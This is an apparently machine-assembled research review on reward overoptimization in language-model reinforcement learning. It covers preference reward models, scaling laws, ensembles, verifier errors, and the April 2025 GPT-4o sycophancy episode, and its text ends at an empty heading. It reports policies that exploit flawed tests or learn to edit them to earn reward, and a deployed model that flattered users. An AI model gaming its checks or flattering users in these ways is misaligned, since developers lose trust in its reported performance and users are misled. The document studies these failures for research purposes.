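# Research priorities for reward overoptimization when frontier reinforcement learning relies on verifiers

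## How reward models and verifiers are used in training

Reward overoptimization happens when an AI model's score on an imperfect reward keeps rising during training while its real performance stalls or falls. In reinforcement learning, a language model produces answers, some procedure scores them, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Most studies of overoptimization have looked at scores from a second neural network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Since late 2024, the companies that build the most capable models have moved much of their reinforcement learning to scores from test suites that run the model's code, programs that compare a final answer with an answer key, and language models that grade against written criteria. Researchers have limited time and computing power to understand or prevent overoptimization,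 and it is not obvious which of these rewards they should focus on.

### Policies, proxy rewards and gold rewards

The model being trained is called the policy. It defines a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt, and training changes that distribution. Training maximizes a score called the proxy reward, which stands in for something harder to obtain, such as the considered judgement of the people who will use the model. To study overoptimization, researchers also need a measurement of that target, called the gold reward. Overoptimization occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising after the gold reward has levelled off or started to fall. Many such cases result from reward hacking, in which the policy earns proxy reward without doing the intended task.

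Collecting enough human judgements for such curves is too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on those labels and tracked both the gold and proxy scores as they optimized against the proxy. The gold score rose and later fell, regularly enough for them to fit formulas to it. A gold reward that comes from a model or a program instead of people is called a synthetic gold reward, and most academic work on overoptimization relies on one.

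### Fitting a reward model to preferences

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, set the pattern for preference reward models. OpenAI had contractors rank four to nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI then removed the final, word-predicting layer from a 6-billion-parameter language model and trained the rest to output a single number for each response, higher for the preferred response in each pair.

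The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects the numbers to the preferences. If response A has score $r_A$ and response B has score $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the person picks A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's actual choice. That loss is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B, so a less likely choice shifts the scores more.

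As Lambert points out in *Lecture 2* of a course on the method, only differences between scores matter in this formula. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, so a reward of 2 means nothing by itself. The fitted model ranks responses against others like those in the comparison data, but it will return a score for any text, including text unlike anything the contractors saw. The labels are also noisy. In the InstructGPT work, the contractors who supplied the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

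### Optimizing against the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The unchanged policy produces n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. Policy-gradient training instead changes the policy's weights. It samples responses, scores them, and raises the probability of those that score above a baseline while lowering the probability of the rest. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, takes its baseline from an additional network that learns to predict the reward.

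Both methods move the policy away from its starting point, and researchers measure the distance as KL divergence, in nats. To estimate it, they draw responses from the new policy and average the logarithm of each response's new probability divided by its old one. If a policy starts out split evenly between two responses and training raises one of them to 90%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. Best-of-n has a closed formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 10 nats for n = 60,000, the largest value Gao and colleagues tried. They also found that reinforcement learning produces far more divergence than best-of-n for a given amount of optimization, so a divergence measured for one method is a poor guide to the other.

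Training can also include a KL divergence penalty to limit overoptimization. InstructGPT's training subtracted a penalty from the reward: a coefficient β times the log-ratio of a response's probability under the current policy to its probability under the starting policy. A large β keeps the policy close to its starting point, where the reward model's judgements are more trustworthy.

### Verifiers and their errors

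A verifier is a procedure that accepts or rejects an output. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) named training with rewards from a verifier "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). The method kept the KL-penalized objective of preference training but replaced the reward model with a function that returned 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The roughly 30,000 prompts covered school and competition mathematics and instructions with constraints that a program can check.

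Lambert's textbook chapter *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* gives two examples of verifiers. In the first, the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20 and puts its final answer in a box. A short program extracts the answer and compares it with 77. In the second, the model writes a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, and the verifier runs it on the inputs 0, 1 and 10 and checks that it returns 0, 1 and 55.

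A verifier produces a false positive when it accepts a wrong output. In the Fibonacci case, a function that stores those three values and returns nonsense for every other input passes all the tests. A false negative is the rejection of a correct output, as when a string-matching checker expects "1/2" and rejects "0.5". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that on one mathematics benchmark a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model acting as verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

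### Group-relative advantage

Much RLVR work uses an algorithm that DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024): Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It does away with PPO's extra network. The policy answers the same question several times, and the group's own average serves as the baseline. The advantage of answer i, meaning the strength and direction of the push it receives, is

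$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

If three of eight sampled answers pass, and the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48. Each passing answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.48, or about +1.29, and each failing answer has an advantage of about −0.77. Training makes the passing answers more likely and the failing answers less likely. If one of the three passing answers is a false positive, it gets the same advantage as the two correct answers, because the algorithm uses only the verifier's verdict.

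A passing answer gets a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group pass. If only one of eight passes, its advantage is about +2.65, roughly twice what it would be in the group with three passes. On a hard question, where correct solutions are rare, a single false positive can therefore receive this larger advantage.

When all eight answers pass, the mean is 1, so every numerator and every advantage is zero. The policy then learns nothing from the question, and the same is true when all eight fail. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, gives the usual remedy, which is to sample more questions than the batch needs and discard those on which the policy scores 0% or 100%. This saves computation, but once a policy triggers a false positive on every attempt at a question, the reward for that question no longer changes the policy and so can't lead it back to the intended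 solution.

Random verifier errors do less harm than errors a policy can learn to exploit. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) combines the two error rates into one index, J = 1 − (false positive rate) − (false negative rate). Subtracting the group mean cancels the constant part of the noise and leaves the learning signal scaled by J. For the two mathematics checkers above, J is about 0.90 and 0.50. The paper predicts that as long as J is above zero, errors slow learning but don't change its direction. This prediction applies only to errors that don't depend on what the response looks like. When a policy can learn to produce the kind of wrong answer that a verifier accepts, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that reward can rise while correctness falls, which is overoptimization against a program instead of a reward model.

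### Model-based graders and rubrics

Many tasks have no answer key or test suite, so a laboratory can have a language model score the outputs during training. This grader may be given a reference answer. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using rules to check answers wherever possible and a reward model to judge whether free-form answers matched the expected ones. The same reward model also scored creative writing, which has no expected answer.

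A rubric breaks the grader's task into a written list of criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question. In one version of their method, a grader answers yes or no on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the response satisfies. Their weights are 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one, so if a rubric had one of each, a response that missed only the important one would score 1.3/2.0, or 0.65. The researchers call rubrics a middle ground between binary correctness and preference rankings, and note that RLVR is the special case of a single criterion checked against a known answer.

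The placement in the middle is fair for the form of the reward, but the errors are still those of a neural network, whatever the list contains. GRPO can also magnify small differences between fractional scores. If seven answers score 0.65 and one scores 0.70, dividing by the small standard deviation gives the eighth an advantage of +2.65, exactly what a lone correct answer gets from a verifier. A grader's slight and possibly mistaken preference can therefore carry as much weight within its group as the difference between right and wrong.

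### From preference training to verifiers

In 2022, OpenAI used preference training to turn GPT-3 into a model that followed instructions. Small projects were already training on the correctness of answers in 2022 and 2023, but DeepSeekMath still paired GRPO with a learned reward model in early 2024. The main shift to rewarding correctness came with reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024. The following January, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made the training method public. A preliminary version, rewarded only for correct answers and correct formatting, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The DeepSeek team didn't use neural reward models for the reasoning tasks because they had seen policies hack them in large-scale training.

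By December 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was calling RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training (quoted in Willison, 2025). In a longer extract on Willison's site, Karpathy adds that RLVR took up computing power originally meant for pretraining and accounted for most of that year's progress in capability. Preference training is still used, but Lambert's *Lecture 5* describes current practice as a mixture of rewards, rubrics and other tools, and the clean contrast between preferences and verifiers as mainly a teaching device.

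According to the same lecture, developers of mathematical reasoning models usually dropped the KL penalty because they thought verifiable rewards resist overoptimization, but the penalty is now returning in long agentic tasks for stability. The original RLVR experiments had already given reason to doubt that verifiable rewards resist overoptimization. When Lambert and colleagues weakened the penalty in those experiments, the policy moved further from its starting point and its average score across a wider set of benchmarks typically fell.

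A researcher deciding where to put effort could reasonably take any of four views:

- Work on learned preference rewards should continue, because qualities such as helpfulness have no automatic check and the existing theory and methods are most developed there.
- Verifier robustness should come first, because reasoning models train heavily against verifiers and will reinforce any false positive they can reach.
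- Model-based graders need the most attention, because they carry reinforcement learning into tasks that no program can check while keeping the weaknesses of a learned judge.
- The neglected problem is side effects, changes that training produces and no part of the reward measures, which even a perfect verifier would miss.

Three questions divide these views:

- How much of frontier training still uses learned rewards?
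- Do results from small models and synthetic gold rewards carry over to training at the frontier?
- Which of this work are researchers outside the laboratories best placed to do?

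## The case for continued work on learned preference rewards

A program can check that a function returns the right numbers, but not whether an explanation suits a beginner or whether a reply to someone in distress is both kind and honest. People often ask language models for this kind of work, and a laboratory that wants to train on it needs a reward that comes from human judgement or a model of it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company considers when it chooses reward signals for ChatGPT: whether responses are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. Automatic checks can settle correctness on some prompts, but the other criteria need a learned reward somewhere in training, even if verifiers use most of the computing power.

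The other half of the case is scientific, because researchers have measured overoptimization of preference reward models more carefully than any other form of the problem. They have formulas for it, and one correctly predicted a result well outside the data it was based on.

### The 2022 scaling laws

The foundation is still the study by Gao and colleagues, in which a large gold model stood in for people and labelled the comparisons that trained the smaller proxies, always marking the response it scored higher as preferred. The researchers then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, in most runs without a KL penalty, and recorded the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point.

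The curves were simplest when they measured distance as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in gold score over the starting policy is

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it is

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients α and β differ by method and proxy. Roughly, α is the rate at which early optimization produces gains, and β is the rate at which the proxy's errors reduce them.

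Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. The best-of-n slope is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper labels α/2β as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The reinforcement learning slope is α − β log d − β, so that curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gain is β times that distance.

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.0 when d, the square root of the KL divergence, is 2. That is a divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 147 samples per prompt. With 60,000 samples, the divergence is 10 nats and the gain falls to 0.66. At 16 nats, the gain would be zero. A proxy with half the β would instead peak at 16 nats with a gain of 2.0, which is twice the improvement at four times the divergence. For reinforcement learning, α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 would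 put the peak at 55 nats with a gain of about 1.5. The gain would then decline slowly, reaching zero only when d is e times its value at the peak.

In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the proxies grew, while the reinforcement learning α hardly changed. A developer could therefore use small reward models to estimate how much optimization a larger one would tolerate. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs with at most 1,000 samples per prompt, about 6 nats, and then found that it held at 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very close to the starting point.

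Results on individual prompts are much noisier than the averages. One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge". With 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which the proxy scored far higher than the sponge and the gold model scored far lower. With 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. The gold reward in these studies is also a model, and its scores can be odd too.

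### Why the gold score falls

Random noise in the proxy can't by itself explain the downturn. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, then selecting on the proxy yields a fixed fraction of the apparent gain:

$$\frac{\text{Var(gold)}}{\text{Var(gold)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

With equal variances, the gold score rises half as much as the proxy score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the training comparisons. In their example, longer answers were better throughout the comparison data, so the proxy learns to reward length and keeps doing so well past the point where readers stop benefiting. They associate β with this kind of failure and interpret its decline in larger proxies as growing robustness.

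The same study varied the amount of data and found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Larger proxies didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass that threshold. Repeating comparisons was no substitute for adding new ones. Four passes over 2,000 pairs produced the same gold score as one pass, while a single pass over 8,000 pairs improved it substantially.

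When Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. The larger policy started higher and gained less. This suggests, reassuringly, that a stronger policy may not find a proxy's weaknesses sooner, but the comparison covers only two sizes, a factor of five apart. Gao and colleagues also warn that the laws may break down once policies are capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

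The KL penalty raised the proxy score that a policy reached at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping training early. The researchers caution that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

Collecting fresh comparisons during training looks more promising, at least in theory. If a developer splits a run of total distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the final gain predicted by the reinforcement learning formula rises by βd log k. In the example above, four rounds would raise the gain from about 1.5 to 3.5. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, but the study didn't test either assumption in a multi-round run.

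### How much robustness more comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of dataset size. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one. They find that with M comparisons and a divergence budget of K nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

Their argument starts from a simplified world. There is a large pool of possible responses, each with an independent gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a fraction p of the pool relevant. The policy sees M comparisons and then picks a relevant response. In that world,

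$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The K part of the bound holds because a policy whose choices are independent of the rewards gets the average reward, and a policy close to it can't do much better. A standard inequality from information theory limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This limit is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). That matches the early, rising part of the 2022 curves, where gold reward grows roughly in proportion to d.

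The bound depends on M because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and provide no information about any others. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are relevant to the prompt. The policy can do no better than pick the best of those, and the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ grows only as σ√(2 log N). The bound holds however the reward model is fitted, because it applies even to a policy that uses the comparisons directly.

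A simple design that compares every pair among about √(2M) responses gives a complete ranking and comes close to this ceiling. With 300,000 comparisons, it ranks 774 responses, whereas the upper bound allows for information about up to 600,000. The logarithm of the larger number is twice that of the smaller, so the two bounds differ by a factor of only √2. Noisy labels change the constants but not the form.

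Because the gain grows with the square root of a logarithm, adding data improves robustness slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by 40%, and doubling the data again would add less than 3%. Doubling the gain achieved with 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion. The safe amount of optimization also grows slowly. Aouad and colleagues recommend setting K in line with log(pM), so each doubling of the data justifies about 0.7 extra nats. In best-of-n sampling, however, this lets n grow in proportion to M.

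The theorem limits how much true reward a policy can gain, but it doesn't predict that true reward will fall. In the simplified world, divergence beyond log(pM) neither helps nor hurts a policy that makes the best use of its comparisons. True reward falls in real runs because proxies generalize wrongly, which the theory doesn't model. The theorem also assumes that the pairs are chosen in advance, without any knowledge of the rewards. Choosing pairs as results come in could narrow the gap between the two bounds, but it wouldn't remove the logarithm, since M comparisons would still cover at most 2M responses. If fresh comparisons help more than this in practice, they do so by correcting a reward model's mistaken extrapolations.

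To test the rule, the researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labeled by that model. For each proxy, they sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the highest gold score that best-of-n selection could reach at any n. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for a line in √M and 57% for a line in M.

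Diminishing returns are therefore well established in this setting, but the square-root form is less certain. A straight line in log M explained 99.0% of the variance for the same proxy, and with noisy labels it fitted that proxy slightly better than the square root did. Only the two larger proxies clearly favour the square root, and each fit rests on ten trained models. The experiments also used no human labels and no policy training. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of the sampled responses that imitates an ideal KL-penalized run, but reinforcement learning can take a policy to responses that would never appear among 8,192 samples.

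### Ensembles of reward models

If more data helps so little, a developer might gain more from training several reward models on the same data. Ideally, the models make different mistakes, so that when one overrates a response, the rest do not. Suppose five models score a response 2.0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.0, and all five give a second response 0.4. Averaging favours the first response, 0.5 to 0.4, because of one high score. Taking the lowest score favours the second, 0.4 to 0.0. A compromise is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. With a multiplier of 0.5, the first response gets about 0.22 and the second 0.4.

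Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested all three rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a replica of the 2022 set-up with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. The five members of each ensemble differed only in the random seed for their final training. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, they saw no overoptimization under the lowest-score and variance-penalty rules. With noisy labels, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over single reward models, although plain averaging still led to overoptimization.

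In reinforcement learning, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, and lost much of its performance. This fits the earlier finding that the penalty behaves like early stopping, since a better reward can be optimized for longer before stopping.

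Results with human preference data are less encouraging. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and turned each into five reward models per task. The 25 reward models for a given task and size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data similar to the training data. But when they were used for optimization, by choosing the best of 16 responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different responses more than half the time.

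That disagreement makes ensembles useful, especially when their members come from separate pretraining runs. On a Reddit summarization task judged by a larger reward model, best-of-n selection with the largest individual reward models beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time on average. Ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run won 87.3% of the time, and those with separate runs won 90%. These gains are modest, given that using separate runs meant pretraining five models.

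Some errors survived because every reward model in the ensemble made them. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length. In a task that rewarded factual consistency, summaries became short and omitted numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. No rule for combining scores helps when all five are wrong in the same direction. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models in an ensemble disagree about borderline cases but extrapolate in the same way far from their training data, where optimization takes the policy.

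In Coste and colleagues' experiments, a slightly different network could imitate the gold model's preferences fairly well, and the ensembles mainly had to average out random errors from training. In the human comparisons of summaries, the preferred summaries were slightly longer and copied slightly more from the original post, and training amplified both tendencies. Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the habit of writing lists had no such visible source in the data. Ensembles are worth using, but Coste and colleagues' more optimistic result probably overstates how much they can help with real data.

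Later work has mostly tried to reduce the compute that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews versions that share one network with several output heads, average the weights of several models into one, or send each response to a few specialized subnetworks. Members of these lighter ensembles tend to have more in common, which is the weakness that matters for overoptimization. Another approach lets the reward model change along with the policy. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. In a small sample, the policy's internal activity differed markedly between overoptimized and normal responses, and the proposed method feeds that activity to the reward model during training.

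### Why benchmarks mislead

Developers usually predict which reward model will produce the best policy by measuring ranking accuracy, the share of cases in which a reward model scores the better response above the worse. This measure predicts policy quality less well than one might hope.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO, but proxies with similar accuracy sometimes produced policies of quite different quality. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the strongest reward models, higher scores on RewardBench, the first widely used reward model benchmark, went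 with worse results after training.

The harder benchmark in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) fixed part of the problem. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 selection. When Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, very poor ones produced poor policies, but those scoring between 50 and 68 on the benchmark all gave about the same result. Policies did much worse when the reward model was derived from a different base model than the policy, however well it scored. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a leading reward model's recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

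Best-of-n sampling picks among responses that the starting policy already produces, so a fixed test set can resemble them. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the responses that the reward model has to score. Its success also depends on more than the reward model's accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a policy learns slowly when the reward model gives the policy's responses nearly equal scores, even if it ranks them perfectly, because the policy gets almost no signal about how to change. Since different policies produce different responses, a reward model that is good for one can be poor for another.

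Some ranking errors can even help training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, consider a policy that often gives a mediocre answer and rarely gives the best one. Suppose the true rewards are 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for the mediocre one and −1 for everything else, and the policy gives the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 30% of the time. The average reward is then −0.44. In the simplest case, training pushes the policy toward each answer by the answer's probability times its advantage over that average, or 0.37 for the mediocre answer and 0.014 for the best. The policy shifts to the mediocre answer and training stalls there, for an arbitrarily long time if the best answer was rare enough at the start. A proxy that wrongly scored the mediocre answer at −1 would lead the policy directly to the best one, but a benchmark would count that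 score as an error.

Shang and colleagues built a version of ranking accuracy that doesn't penalize harmless kinds of errors. When they trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, it usually predicted the policy's improvement better than standard ranking accuracy did. But its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

An alternative is to test reward models directly for overoptimization, but this can be taken too far. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that benchmarks work better when they include many comparisons per prompt and responses from many different models. They also found that a benchmark tuned to track overoptimization extremely closely became worse at predicting some kinds of downstream performance, which suggests that a reward model that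 is hard to exploit isn't necessarily useful for training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented production failure of a preference reward happened at OpenAI, which released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April OpenAI had changed the model's system prompt, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

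According to OpenAI, the GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

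The checks before release failed. Offline evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the numbers were positive. The trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so part of the trial had the same bias as part of the reward. Eisenstein and colleagues had found a milder version of this problem in laboratory experiments. They saw less reward hacking when they judged their policies with a reward model trained on the same preference data than when they used a language model that had not been trained on those data.

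OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes the thumbs signal and repeats the training, so how much the signal contributed to the problem remains a judgement. The scaling laws would not have predicted the episode either, because they describe the gap between a proxy and the labels it learned from. In this case the labels were a poor guide to what was good for users, and Gao and colleagues explicitly leave the gap between labels and users' interests out of their study. The episode is good evidence that preference rewards still matter in products that very many people use. It also suggests that research on these rewards should spend more effort on what the labels measure and less on fitting the labels accurately.

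### Whether the laws outlive the method

Critics can object that most of this research agenda concerns a method in decline. The experiments used a reward model fitted to pairwise comparisons, a short run of PPO or best-of-n sampling, and a chatbot that answers a single question. A laboratory that trains a coding agent against test suites has little use for the β of a 12-million-parameter reward model.

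The usual defence is that the results concern any learned proxy, and parts of them do. The formula for selecting on a noisy score doesn't mention preferences. The bound from Aouad and colleagues applies to whatever anyone builds from M comparisons, including a language model trained on them to act as a grader. Some of the theory even reaches programmatic checks. Shang and colleagues trained a small model with GRPO on prompts that each carried two constraints a program could verify. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could leave the policy stuck on the easy one, while paying only for full success let it learn both. This is the trap of the mediocre answer again, with no reward model involved. (In some of their other runs, partial credit worked and all-or-nothing rewards failed.)

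The defence is weaker for the quantitative laws, the agenda's main selling point. None of these studies fitted α and β to a rubric-based grader or a test suite. A language model prompted to act as a grader may not have been trained on any relevant comparisons, in which case M has no clear value and the data bound offers no guidance. The bound also assumes normally distributed rewards, so a better response always exists further out in the tail. A pass-or-fail task has no such tail, because there is nothing left to gain once every answer is correct. A verifier's errors can also differ in kind from a reward model's. The smooth curves depend on a reward model's tendency to go wrong gradually as responses become stranger, whereas a test suite can be reliable until the policy learns to edit the tests, and then fail completely.

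## The case for work on verifier robustness

Reasoning models now get much of their training signal from verifiers, and training reinforces any answer a verifier accepts, including wrong ones. Little theory explains which verifier errors matter. Gupta and Joshi call this the largest gap in the field, because researchers have analyzed random errors but have no equivalent analysis of errors that a policy can learn to trigger. Those who would prioritize verifier robustness want to close that gap and measure how often real verifiers make mistakes.

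### A policy that inherits its exploits

Consider one coding question. Before training, a policy answers it correctly 30% of the time, exploits a flaw in the tests 5% of the time, and is plainly wrong the other 65%. The verifier gives a reward of 1 to correct answers and exploits and 0 to everything else. With a KL penalty of strength β, this training problem has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

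$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Correct answers and exploits earn the same reward, so they get the same factor, and their six-to-one ratio never changes.

| KL coefficient β | Correct | Exploit | Plainly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0% | 5.0% | 65.0% |
| 1 | 50.9% | 8.5% | 40.6% |
| 0.5 | 68.5% | 11.4% | 20.1% |
| 0.2 | 84.7% | 14.1% | 1.2% |
| Approaching 0 | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% |

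As the penalty shrinks, exploits approach 5/35, or 14.3% of all answers. Training removes rejected answers without changing the proportions of accepted ones, so the policy's exploits come from its starting point. This is fairly reassuring because correct answers nearly triple along with exploits, and reward and real performance rise together.

It is less reassuring on hard questions. If the policy starts out correct 1% of the time and exploits the flaw 4% of the time, the same formula gives 20% correct answers and 80% exploits. Across the two questions, exploits rise from 22.5% to 47% of accepted answers, although the ratio of exploits to correct answers on each question stays the same. A rising overall share of exploits is therefore weak evidence that training has favoured them over correct answers.

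### Why shared parameters change the result

The formula treats each question separately. A real policy is a single network, so an update that makes an answer more likely on one question can make it more likely on others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use inheritance as a baseline and study how this sharing makes training deviate from that baseline.

A simplified version of their argument follows one particular wrong answer, which the policy gives equally often on every question. Let V be the policy's overall pass rate. Where the verifier accepts the wrong answer, its advantage over the average is 1 − V. Where the verifier rejects it, its advantage is −V. If the verifier accepts it on a fraction u of the questions, and updates carry over equally between all of them, the average push is

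$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V$$

At a pass rate of 35%, an exploit that works on half of the questions gets a push of +0.15, while one that works on a tenth of them gets −0.25. The threshold rises as the policy improves. At a pass rate of 80%, the exploit that works on half of the questions gets −0.30, so training can amplify it early and suppress it later. Correct answers gain little this way if they differ from question to question. In the full version, each question is weighted by how often the policy gives the wrong answer to it and how strongly updates carry over.

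Li and colleagues tested this on single-digit multiplication, using a transformer with about 100,000 parameters. There were 64 questions and 100 possible answers, few enough to calculate every probability exactly. The verifier always accepted one wrong answer per question, and the researchers varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer. When each question had a different one, exploits fell from about 13% of accepted answers to 2.5%, and true accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 questions shared one, exploits averaged 16% and accuracy 84%, with wide variation between runs, even though the verifier's error rate was the same. When each question had a separate copy of the network, the number of questions sharing an exploit no longer mattered.

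A further experiment compared two ways of patching a verifier. The starting model had learned two exploits for each question, one that worked on every question and one that worked only on that question. One patch removed the common exploit, and the other removed all the individual ones. Both patches eliminated the same number of wrongly accepted question-answer pairs, so an audit that counts errors would rate them equally. After training, true accuracy was up to 38 points higher with the common exploit removed than with the individual ones removed. The verifier's reward was above 97% in both cases, so a developer watching the reward would have seen nothing wrong.

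The 38-point gap appeared at a higher learning rate than the researchers' selection rule would choose. At the chosen rate, the gap was 8 points (98.7% against 90.9%). A control policy with separate parameters for each question had a gap of 6 points, so sharing explains most of the large gap but perhaps none of the smaller one. The learning rate also affected whether exploits ended above or below their starting level, but widely shared exploits ended up more common than narrow ones at every rate where training converged.

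A stronger KL penalty pulls the policy back toward the behavior it inherited from the reference model, which doesn't always help. When each exploit worked on only one question, a strong penalty kept training from suppressing the exploits, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. All of these exploits were identical strings that the researchers had planted. Nobody has yet measured the corresponding quantities in a language model, where a shared exploit is more likely to be a method than a string.

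### What training data reveal

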